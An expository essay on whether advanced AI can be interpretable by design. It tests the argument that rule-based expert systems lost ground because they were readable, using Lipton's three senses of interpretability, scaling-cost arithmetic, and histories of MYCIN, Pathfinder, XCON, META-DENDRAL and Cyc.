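# Why rule-based and fuzzy AI lost ground, and what that predicts for interpretable AI

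## What interpretable AI means, and the argument to be tested

In artificial intelligence (AI), interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a system gets from its input to its output. The leading AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which applied if-then rules from human specialists, and anyone with enough patience could read the rules. Most AI today runs on neural networks, which consist of millions or billions of numbers with no evident meaning to a person. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

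Some researchers want to build advanced AI whose workings people can read, as they could with expert systems. Others take the decline of expert systems as a sign that this is impossible, or that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. Who is right depends partly on why the older systems lost ground and partly on what "interpretable" means.

### Rules, networks and training

An if-then rule joins a condition to a conclusion. A bank might have the rule "if the applicant's income is below 40,000, then refuse the loan." *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a loan refusal like this to show what a readable explanation looks like and how it can fail. The second reason in its example is that the applicant's "character" was too low, which is no help to anyone who doesn't know what the bank means by character. An expert system keeps many such rules in a rule base.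 A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to each case and can use the conclusion of one rule as a condition for the next.

A neural network does this kind of job with arithmetic. Suppose it receives an applicant's income and debts, in tens of thousands. A single unit of the network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.8 and −1.1, an income of 3.5 and debts of 2 give 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6. The unit then applies a simple function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero) and passes the result to the next layer of units. This unit is easy to interpret on its own because its weights show that income raises the sum and debt lowers it. But a unit in the fifth layer combines the outputs of units in the fourth, which combined those of the third, so its weights usually apply to quantities that have no name.

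These weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. A program that gets its rules or weights from data is a learned system, and one whose rules people wrote is a hand-written system. Although neural networks are opaque, a learned system can be as readable as the hand-written expert systems were. For example, an algorithm can use data to build a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read.

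### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton split model transparency into three properties.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the answer in reasonable time. This depends mostly on the model's size. Lipton concluded that rules, linear formulas and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a long enough rule list can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A large decision tree may contain thousands of questions, but any single case passes through only a few of them, so a person could follow each decision without ever understanding the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares current interpretable models, limits the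 depth of its standard decision trees for this reason.

*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a question in a decision tree that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A decomposable model can be any size. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) describes Cyc as a project whose engineers wrote millions of rules by hand to capture common sense. A person can read those rules one at a time but could not hold them all in mind. A model's parts can also mislead even when each has an intuitive meaning. Lipton points out that a linear model may link vaccination to higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its other inputs include signs of old age or weak immunity.

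The third property, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a single solution, even on unseen data. Deep neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three properties.

A widely cited survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the three properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not quite hold under Lipton's definitions. A one-line formula over two anonymous inputs is simulatable because a person can easily step through it, but it is not decomposable because none of its parts has a meaning.

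Whether advanced AI can be interpretable depends heavily on which sense of the word is meant. If "interpretable" means that one person can step through the whole system, then by definition no large system qualifies. It is still an open question whether a system can grow very large while its parts keep their meanings. The usual definition of *interpretable by design*, that people can read and understand the parts that compute the answer, is close to decomposability.

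### By design or after training

In a system that is interpretable by design, the rule used to refuse a loan is itself the explanation. The alternative is to train an opaque model and then use a second method to explain it. That method might fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour for cases close to one applicant's and report that income mattered most. Lipton notes that explaining a model after training has the advantage that it does not reduce predictive performance. He also notes that people explain their own decisions after the fact, with reasons that may have little to do with how they made them. In hiring and college admissions, he says, talk of "leadership" has disguised discrimination.

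An explanation produced after training can be plausible but wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with probes, which are small classifiers that try to recover a piece of information from a network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the network uses it. The paper's researchers work for Guide Labs, a company that builds language models to be interpretable by design, so they have a stake in this criticism. But Barez and colleagues, who mostly study ordinary networks, agree about probes, and add that researchers can learn more by altering the internal numbers and checking whether the output changes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a stronger conclusion, that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than opaque models explained afterward.

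### From expert systems to deep learning

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dates the expert-system era from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. The first expert system was DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum developed to identify the chemical composition of materials, according to *Information Systems Dynamics* (2021). MYCIN, which gave medical advice, followed in the 1970s. The first fuzzy controllers, which run machines by blending several rules according to how strongly each applies, also appeared that decade. Neural networks were out of favour, partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 what certain networks could not compute. In the early 1980s the Japanese government started its Fifth Generation project to build parallel computers for expert systems, but by the end of the decade optimism had turned back into scepticism, as *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*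 (2025) recounts. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and others showed that networks could learn useful internal representations. Hand-designed AI still won a famous victory in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Learning from data then took over, with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

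### The pessimistic argument

Many people draw a lesson from this history, and it has three premises:

1. Interpretable systems lost to opaque ones.
2. They lost because they were interpretable.
3. The same cause will act on advanced AI.

If all three hold, anyone who tries to build advanced AI that is interpretable by design should expect to lose as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a set of human-readable rules could completely describe a large language model (LLM), a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, but expert systems are weaker than LLMs. Cheng concludes that no such set exists, and that whatever LLMs can do beyond expert systems is exactly what rules cannot capture.

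The first premise is largely true, but losing ground once is weaker evidence than it seems. Neural networks also lost ground after 1969, when they were as opaque as they are now.

Cheng's proof depends mainly on the second premise but treats it only briefly. The expert systems that failed were readable, but they were also hand-written, shallow and small, and any of these other properties could have caused the failure. A few steps usually led from the facts of a case to a conclusion, whereas a deep network builds up intermediate results over many layers (in AlexNet, early layers detected edges and later ones responded to increasingly complex patterns). Expert systems also had only hundreds or thousands of rules, while a modern network has billions of weights. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts the readable reasoning of expert systems among their strengths and attributes their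 failure to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Getting knowledge out of specialists and into formal rules was slow and expensive, and the specialists often could not say what they knew. An algorithm that found readable rules in data would avoid this problem, because it comes from writing rules by hand.

Cheng replies that specialists could not state their knowledge because its parts depend on one another continuously. A butcher's best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last cut. Cheng argues that no number of separate if-then rules can represent these dependencies. If-then rules with sharp thresholds do handle smooth relationships badly, but fuzzy controllers already produced smooth outputs from readable rules. Cheng also concedes elsewhere in the paper that a sufficiently thick manual could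 in theory cover every branch. This is plainly right for a language model, which takes a limited length of text made from a finite stock of word pieces. A finite list of rules, one for each possible input, would describe the model completely, though the list would be absurdly long and nobody would learn anything from it. The proof therefore rules out a complete description of the kind that engineers could write in the 1980s, but not a large learned system with meaningful parts.

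Testing the second premise requires varying the four properties separately. Cyc kept its rules readable and hand-written but had many more of them. A decision tree fitted to data is also readable, but an algorithm writes its rules. The models of Madsen and colleagues are learned, deep and large, and their builders try to keep one stage of the computation readable. If systems improve sharply when the only change is that their rules are learned instead of hand-written, readability was not what held them back. If they stay weak until their builders give up readability, that supports the pessimists.

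Some writers defend the third premise without relying on the history. The blogger 1a3orn's 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* attributes the difficulty to the subject matter, since any model that predicted all human writing as well as GPT-4 did would have to encode an understanding of the whole world, and would be hard to read at first whatever its components. The essay is fairly hopeful about reading such models after training. Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of prediction. It cites Shane Legg's result that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. A short, elegant learning algorithm may therefore exist and still turn into something that looks like noise once it has learned.

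A commenter on Wyeth's essay puts this as a dilemma. If the source code of the future AI contains facts such as that tires are usually black, people must write down all such facts by hand, and the code becomes too long to read. If it doesn't, the code defines a learning algorithm, which may well be simple, but so was the one that produced GPT-3. This is a good argument against relying on algorithmic transparency, but it leaves out the possibility of a learning algorithm that stores what it learns in parts people can read. Legg's result limits how small such a system could be but has no bearing on whether its parts could have meanings.

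### Fixed and growing cost

Whether that third possibility is practical depends on how much accuracy is lost, or how much extra computation is needed, when builders make a model interpretable. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability always has such a drawback. Rossberg and colleagues describe one camp that expects simpler models to be less accurate, and another that accepts the trade-off in theory but says it seldom appears in practice. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) side with the first camp in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, arguing that a readable structure restricts which functions a model can represent. They also treat high complexity as uninterpretable by definition, which again leans towards simulatability.

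For advanced AI, the way the cost changes with scale matters as much as its size today. Suppose an interpretable model always needs 2 times the compute of an equally good opaque one. That cost is fixed. Suppose instead that it needs 2 times the compute at small scale and 20 times at large scale. That cost is growing. If the large scale is a thousand times the small one and the trend continues, the two cases separate like this:

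| Compute for the opaque model | Interpretable model, fixed cost | Interpretable model, growing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000,000 |

A developer whose compute quadruples every year would make up the fixed penalty in six months at any scale. The growing penalty would put that developer more than two years behind at the scale in the table's middle row, and nearly four years behind at the scale in the bottom row.

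Small differences in trend are enough to produce this. Researchers often find that a model's loss, the error that training reduces, falls with compute C roughly as a × C^(−b). The ratio of compute that the interpretable and opaque models need for equal loss stays constant if they share the exponent b, but grows as C^(b/b′ − 1) if the interpretable model has a smaller exponent b′. Madsen and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.060 for their ordinary language models. An interpretable model with an exponent of 0.045 would produce the growing column of the table, where the ratio rises tenfold for every thousandfold rise in the opaque model's compute.

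The third premise fails if interpretability carries only a modest, fixed penalty, even if readability did ruin the expert systems. A growing penalty would make the pessimists' forecast come true, whatever ruined those systems. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), also from Guide Labs, calls the penalty for its design a "fixed tax". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses a different design that sets most of a network's weights to zero. It puts the compute these models need at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of comparable capability. A penalty that large would keep such models away from the frontier even if it never grew.

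## How an expert system reasoned and explained itself

The pessimistic argument rests on the assumption that expert systems were interpretable. MYCIN is a good test of this because its builders at Stanford wanted doctors to be able to question it and later wrote at length about its shortcomings. In the *Foreword* to their book, the computer scientist Allen Newell calls MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems", although the Stanford laboratory preferred to give that title to DENDRAL.

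Work on MYCIN began in 1972. Its task was to choose antibiotics for patients with meningitis or blood infections. Doctors often have to start treating these patients a day or two before the laboratory can identify the organism, so the program had to work out which organisms were likely and select drugs that would cover them. It eventually contained about 450 rules and about 1,000 facts in tables.

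### Rules, questions and explanations

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) uses MYCIN's Rule 009 as an example. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test) and round, the rule treats this as strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis.

MYCIN stored this rule as a few lines of code. The builders made all the rules from about 60 basic functions and gave each one an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. The English therefore described the same code that produced the answer.

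The program reasoned backward, from what it needed to find out to the facts that would settle it. One consultation went like this:

1. The goal was to identify an organism, so MYCIN collected the rules that draw conclusions about identity.
2. Rule 009 was no help because this organism was rod-shaped. Rule 003 could help, but it required the organism's broader category, which became a new goal.
3. Rule 037 draws conclusions about category. It applies if the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital.
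4. MYCIN had already established the first three conditions. It had no rule for working out the fourth, so it asked the user.

Forward reasoning starts from known facts and applies every rule whose conditions they meet. MYCIN used it sparingly, for example to conclude that a patient was not pregnant as soon as the user entered the patient's sex as male.

The user could type WHY instead of answering the question about the hospital. MYCIN then displayed Rule 037, listing the three established conditions separately from the open one. If the user typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. The user could also type HOW and the number of a condition. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN displayed Rule 027, which had supplied the evidence. For the dye test, the reply was "You said so", with the number of the earlier question.

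MYCIN produced these replies from a record of its goals and the rules it had tried. They showed the steps the program had taken, whereas an explanation produced for a model after training may not show the steps that model took.

### Weighing uncertain evidence

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much a piece of evidence should lower or raise belief in a conclusion. The conclusion itself is either true or false, so a certainty factor is different from the degrees of truth in fuzzy systems. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them with this formula:

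CF = a + b(1 − a)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule removes 40% of the doubt the first one left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, David Heckerman works out what this formula assumes. Suppose a piece of evidence is λ times as probable if the conclusion is true as if it is false. If a positive certainty factor stands for 1 − 1/λ, the formula follows exactly from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 then correspond to λ values of 2.5 and 1.67. Multiplying these gives 4.17, and 1 − 1/4.17 is 0.76. With this combined evidence, a conclusion that started at a probability of 20% would rise to about 51%, not 76%. But multiplying the two λ values is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when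 the conclusion is true and when it is false.

Heckerman uses news reports of the Chernobyl disaster to illustrate the problem. Radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths. Suppose each report has a certainty factor of 0.6. The formula gives 0.84 after two reports and 0.94 after three. But if all three outlets relied on the same telephone interview, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the total should stay at 0.6. The formula still gives 0.94 because it uses only the certainty factors, not where the reports came from.

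MYCIN's builders knew about the double counting. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they explain that they wanted rules to overlap because doctors often lack some test results, and a second route to a conclusion keeps the program working. But when all the results were available, the program could count related evidence twice. The rule writers had to compensate by hand, for example by putting related findings into a single rule or adjusting the factors.

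The factors had also come to represent more than belief, because an organism's number partly reflected the danger of leaving that organism untreated. A reader who saw a factor of 0.4 could not tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from caution. Because the number had no single clear meaning, it lacked what Lipton calls decomposability.

### Bayesian networks and Pathfinder

Double counting is part of a wider problem with uncertain if-then rules. Unlike logical rules, they often can't be applied safely without considering what else is known. In another of Heckerman's examples, two neighbours phone a man to report that his burglar alarm is ringing, and the rule "if alarm, then burglary" raises his belief in a burglary. He then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He should now be more confident that the alarm rang but less confident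 that there was a burglary. But the rule raises his belief in a burglary whenever his belief in the alarm rises.

Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary does not fix this. If the neighbours had not called, news of an earthquake would make a burglary seem less likely for no reason. To get every case right, the builders would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

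A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, handles such cases with a diagram and a set of probabilities. Its builder typically draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, then estimates how probable each effect is for every combination of its causes. The alarm has two possible causes, so it needs four probabilities: 0.01 if neither happens, 0.95 for a burglary alone, 0.2 for an earthquake alone and 0.96 for both. With all of Heckerman's numbers, the two phone calls raise the probability of a burglary from 1 in 10,000 to about 16 in 10,000. The newscast then raises the probability that the alarm rang from 17% to 73%, while the probability of a burglary falls to about 6 in 10,000. In the Chernobyl case, arrows from the interview to the three reports would prevent the double counting.

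Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, applied this method to more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions. The first treated all findings as independent once the disease was known, and the second included the dependencies between them. The second version took about 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for the first, and the expert had to estimate 13,736 probabilities.

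The second version agreed with the reference diagnosis on 50 of 53 cases and the first version on 47, a small difference. The reference was Nathwani's judgement from the same list of findings, and Nathwani had also supplied the probabilities, so the test shows how well each version reproduced one expert's opinion. Nathwani also rated the second version's answers about one point higher out of ten, without knowing which version had produced them.

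The second version was clearly better in 12 cases, and the dependencies contributed in eight of these. In five of the eight, the system was more accurate because its structure matched how the expert thought, which led to better estimates. For example, Nathwani found it easier to judge the likely colour of a cell's interior after specifying the kind of cell.

Pathfinder was readable in a different way from MYCIN. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a consultation in which the leading candidates are early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of lymph tissue. The program recommends looking for a particular type of cell, and a bar chart shows how each possible finding would shift the balance between the two diseases. Nobody could have worked through all of Pathfinder's probabilities by hand, so it had little simulatability, but its nodes and probabilities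 had medical meanings. Pathologists used a commercial version called Intellipath. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the original MYCIN, also came to favour belief networks. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, concludes that they overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. In this case, researchers corrected a weakness of rule-based systems without switching to an opaque model.

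### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN chose drugs well despite its faulty arithmetic. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a doctor unfamiliar with its methods had selected from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten recommendations per case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged them without knowing who had made them or that one source was a computer program.

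| Source of treatment | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

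MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the highest-rated specialist received 50. This supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The sample was also small, at ten cases, and people had already examined the patients and written the summaries.

The experts disagreed with one another, so even a system at expert level could get a rating of only 65%. In one case described by Yu and colleagues, MYCIN recommended penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

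Even so, MYCIN never entered routine use. Its builders never tested it on hospital wards and retired its medical rule base in 1978. The reasons they give in *Major Lessons from This Work* are mostly practical. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, though another computer in the same building could have supplied some of them. They could not enter an important fact until the program asked about it. MYCIN covered only a narrow range of infections, and it ran on expensive computers that hospitals did not have. The builders also struggled to find funding for the medical side of the project.

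They do not list readable rules among the drawbacks. Their survey suggested that doctors would not accept a program without explanations, and they thought MYCIN's own explanations were too limited.

### What the rules left out

Those limits became obvious when William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, tried to use the rules to teach medical students. He had built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on the assumption that experts' rules would make sense to learners. The 1983 article *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* explains why they often did not. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the edited version of that article, discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can prescribe tetracycline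 anyway if the infection might kill the child, but MYCIN had no way to work out that exception. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule that pairs two drugs without mentioning that they work better together.

The rules also didn't state the strategy behind the order of MYCIN's questions. Rule 543 has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking steroids. If all four hold, the rule lists *E. coli* and two similar bacteria as possible causes. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them in sequence, so it established the kind of infection before checking for steroid use. The rule also doesn't show that only the fourth condition is a specific reason to suspect these bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune system and let organisms that normally live in the body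 cause disease.

MYCIN asked some questions in an order that had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and the rule for steroids has a higher number, so MYCIN considered alcoholism first. If a user typed WHY, the program displayed the rule that needed the answer, but it could not explain why that question came before another.

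MYCIN was therefore interpretable in a narrower sense than its dialogues suggest. Users could find out exactly which rules had led to a recommendation, but not why a rule was true, when to make an exception, or why the program pursued one possibility before another. The builders decided against publishing the rules as a reference for doctors because, in their words, the rules were "not readable as text".

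This also made the system hard to modify. When Clancey's group reorganised the rules, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what the conditions were for.

Asking the experts for their reasons would not have fully solved the problem. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. The intermediate steps are usually the same from one patient to the next, so experienced doctors don't need to think them through. A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) described such justifications as after-the-fact accounts of a rule's design. They help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

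NEOMYCIN, which came out of this reorganisation in the early 1980s, separated medical knowledge from strategy. It arranged diseases in an explicit hierarchy and labelled the relationships between them, such as "subtype" and "cause". General rules used these labels. Under one rule, the program pursued any unusual causes of a disease. For bacterial meningitis, it looked up the organisms labelled as unusual causes and investigated each in turn. It asked whether the patient's defences were weakened before asking specifically about a low white blood cell count, as a doctor would.

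Writing the strategy down separately allowed a program to explain why it asked its questions in a particular order. But NEOMYCIN did not use the underlying medical reasons, such as how steroids weaken the immune system, and some of its strategy was still implicit in the order of its general rules.

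## Why expert systems stopped spreading

Unlike MYCIN, XCON went into daily use, so it can show how a rule base holds up over years of work. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, relied on this expert system from 1980 to check customers' orders, and many other companies built systems of their own. By 1992 most early commercial expert systems had fallen out of use. People who built, sold or studied them have blamed the cost of upkeep, the difficulty of getting knowledge from specialists, a shortage of rules, bad management and weak demand.

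### XCON and the cost of upkeep

A VAX computer from Digital typically had about 90 components, which customers chose from a wide range. Some orders left out an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand until John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program to do it. The program, first called R1 and later XCON, corrected each order and drew diagrams showing where the parts should go. McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that Digital's manufacturing staff had been using it regularly since January 1980.

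Digital had already failed three times to automate the job. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) attributes these failures partly to standard programming methods, which made it hard to see how the pieces of a program interacted and to add new knowledge. At this stage, explicit rules made programs easier to maintain.

*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a short profile of the program, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. That estimate depends on a guess about what Digital would have spent without the program. At a later meeting of the field's pioneers, Edward Feigenbaum, who led the DENDRAL project, put the cost of maintaining XCON at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars (transcript in the Computer History Museum's *AI*, 2018). If both numbers are right, maintenance cost about a ninth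 as much as the program saved.

That upkeep took a great deal of work. XCON had about 750 rules when Digital received it from Carnegie Mellon. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, says that the company's engineers needed about a year and much outside help before they could maintain it themselves. Digital later put new maintainers through a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which works out to roughly 12 rules every working day.

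Much of this work had little to do with the form of the rules. Bobrow and colleagues report that, of 2,500 rules Digital added to the original system, about 35% covered new types of computer and 15% covered new tasks, such as laying out cables. Wright (1993), describing a similar program at AT&T, cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. Any program for this job would have had to keep up with the catalogue. A learned system would have needed fresh examples, which don't exist for a machine that nobody has ordered yet.

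The rest of the difficulty came from how the rules interacted. XCON ran in a language called OPS5, which works in cycles. In each cycle, the program finds every rule whose conditions match the current facts, picks one, carries out its action and starts again. If several rules match, OPS5 chooses between them using general principles that aren't written in the rules. For example, it favours rules that match recently added facts, and then rules with more conditions.

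Editing one rule in an expert system can stop another from being applied. Suppose one rule has two conditions, that the program is placing a module and that the box has a free slot, and it puts the module in that slot. A second rule adds a third condition, that the module is a multiplexer, and first checks that the panel has room for it. Both rules match when a multiplexer comes up and, other things being equal, the second wins because it has more conditions. An engineer then adapts the first rule to a new kind of box by adding two conditions, one about the box's model and one about its power supply. The first rule now has four conditions and the second has three, so the first wins whenever the program fills one of the new boxes, and multiplexers go in without the check. Each rule still makes sense by itself, so an engineer who reads only the edited one has no reason to suspect a problem.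 A base of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs. Most never compete, but an engineer can't tell from a rule's text which ones do.

*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and points out that rules in large systems seldom come with a stated purpose. Clancey had found the same problem in MYCIN, where the program's strategy was hidden in the order of its rules.

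Digital responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. RIME made programmers give each rule an explicit role. Some rules proposed next steps, others chose between the proposals, and others carried out the chosen step. Engineers could then read how the program decided between competing actions instead of predicting OPS5's choice. While the rewrite was still under way, Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it might make maintenance, so their paper is evidence of what Digital hoped for, not of the result.

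Upkeep was a burden, but it does not explain why companies would abandon a system like XCON, since Bobrow and colleagues judged the cost high but "very worthwhile". The burden also does not count against readability. The rules were hard to change because an important part of the program's behaviour was not written down where people could read it, and Digital responded by writing more of it down.

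### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) called acquiring expert knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful AI systems. He argued that much of this knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice that textbooks don't record, so someone has to work through many specific cases with the expert and turn the expert's decisions into rules.

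Feigenbaum's own main example, PUFF, shows that this could be quick. The work on PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from a breathing test, took less than 50 hours of a lung specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks from the engineers. The builders reused MYCIN's inference engine and drew 55 rules from 100 cases with the specialist's help. The specialist was sometimes surprised or frustrated when the rules led logically to a wrong diagnosis, and the builders then corrected the rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90–100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match.

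The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck was worst where the knowledge was broad or kept changing. XCON, which had to keep up with new computer models, took more than 50 person-years. PUFF had the narrower task of interpreting a fixed set of lung measurements, and the way lungs work did not change.

Feigenbaum also described a way around it. DENDRAL identified molecules with the help of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures them. To do this it needed rules about which bonds break, and chemists had supplied them by hand. A companion program, META-DENDRAL, learned such rules from the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew:

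1. It interpreted each data point as the possible result of breaking particular bonds, and added up the evidence for each kind of break.
2. It searched for rules, starting with the most general one possible and making it more specific step by step. It dropped any line of search that had no supporting evidence, and stopped when a rule applied to too few molecules.
3. It merged rules that rested on the same evidence and tightened those that made false predictions.

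META-DENDRAL's rules had the same readable form as the chemists' rules. In some tests, the program recreated rule sets that experts had already provided. It also found new rules for several groups of ring-shaped molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out, and a major chemistry journal published them in 1976. This is direct evidence that readability did not cause the bottleneck, since an algorithm avoided the bottleneck and still produced readable rules.

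META-DENDRAL had two advantages that most projects lacked. Chemists had already settled on a suitable vocabulary of atoms and bonds, and they had plenty of examples with known answers. In a later session of the 2018 meeting (Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018), Reid Smith, who had built expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, said he never saw enough labelled examples to train a modern learning system. Feigenbaum agreed. His team had used about 215 cases for its lung program, each with a doctor's explanation of the diagnosis. "We wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust," he said. The gold dust is what a neural network needs, perhaps 100,000 labelled cases without explanations, and before the internet almost nobody could collect that many.

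For most tasks in the 1980s, the realistic alternative to hand-written rules was an ordinary program or a person, not a neural network.

### Cyc and the shortage of rules

Perhaps expert systems failed because they contained too little knowledge. A medical program lacked such basic facts as that patients age or that dead people don't need antibiotics, so it could make absurd mistakes just outside its specialty. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply this missing common sense. Engineers would write down everyday knowledge in formal logic until the program had enough of it to learn the rest by reading. Lenat expected reading to take over from hand entry around the mid-1990s.

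The Cyc project took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions, according to Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*. That is about $7 per assertion, which is not obviously expensive, but Liu finds that the breakthrough repeatedly predicted by Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, did not arrive. Liu also argues that the company behind Cyc made its money with standard methods that larger firms also offered, and sees the project's failure as strong evidence against building general intelligence out of symbolic logic.

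Lenat defended the project until his death. In a 2023 paper, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could trace a conclusion through every step of a long argument, which language models could not reliably do, and that the two kinds of system should work together. Lenat's company outlasted nearly all of its contemporaries. At the 2018 meeting, Peter Friedland, a co-founder of the expert-system company IntelliCorp, said that Lenat had deliberately kept his company small and relied on dependable funding.

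Cyc is good evidence that adding more hand-written rules was not enough. Its much larger rule base did not start to learn by itself, and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck remained after decades of work. Cyc is weaker evidence about the effect of readability, because its assertions were both readable and hand-written throughout. A project that learned 30 million readable assertions from data would have tested readability separately from hand-writing.

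### Systems that worked and were abandoned

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced commercial systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987 and interviewed people about them by telephone. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, while most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The main reasons were that users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, the handover from development to maintenance had gone badly, or the organisation's priorities had changed. Failure to meet technical or economic goals was a less common reason.

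The interviews could understate technical problems, because people who worked on a system may prefer to blame management. Some of the managerial causes are also partly technical. Losing a developer, for example, does more damage if nobody else can tell how the rules interact. Clancey's group could still ask the people who wrote MYCIN's rules what they had meant, but a company whose rule writers had left had nobody to ask. Gill's findings therefore fit the evidence from XCON quite well. A department with one expert system and one enthusiast, unlike Digital, could not afford a permanent maintenance group and a training programme.

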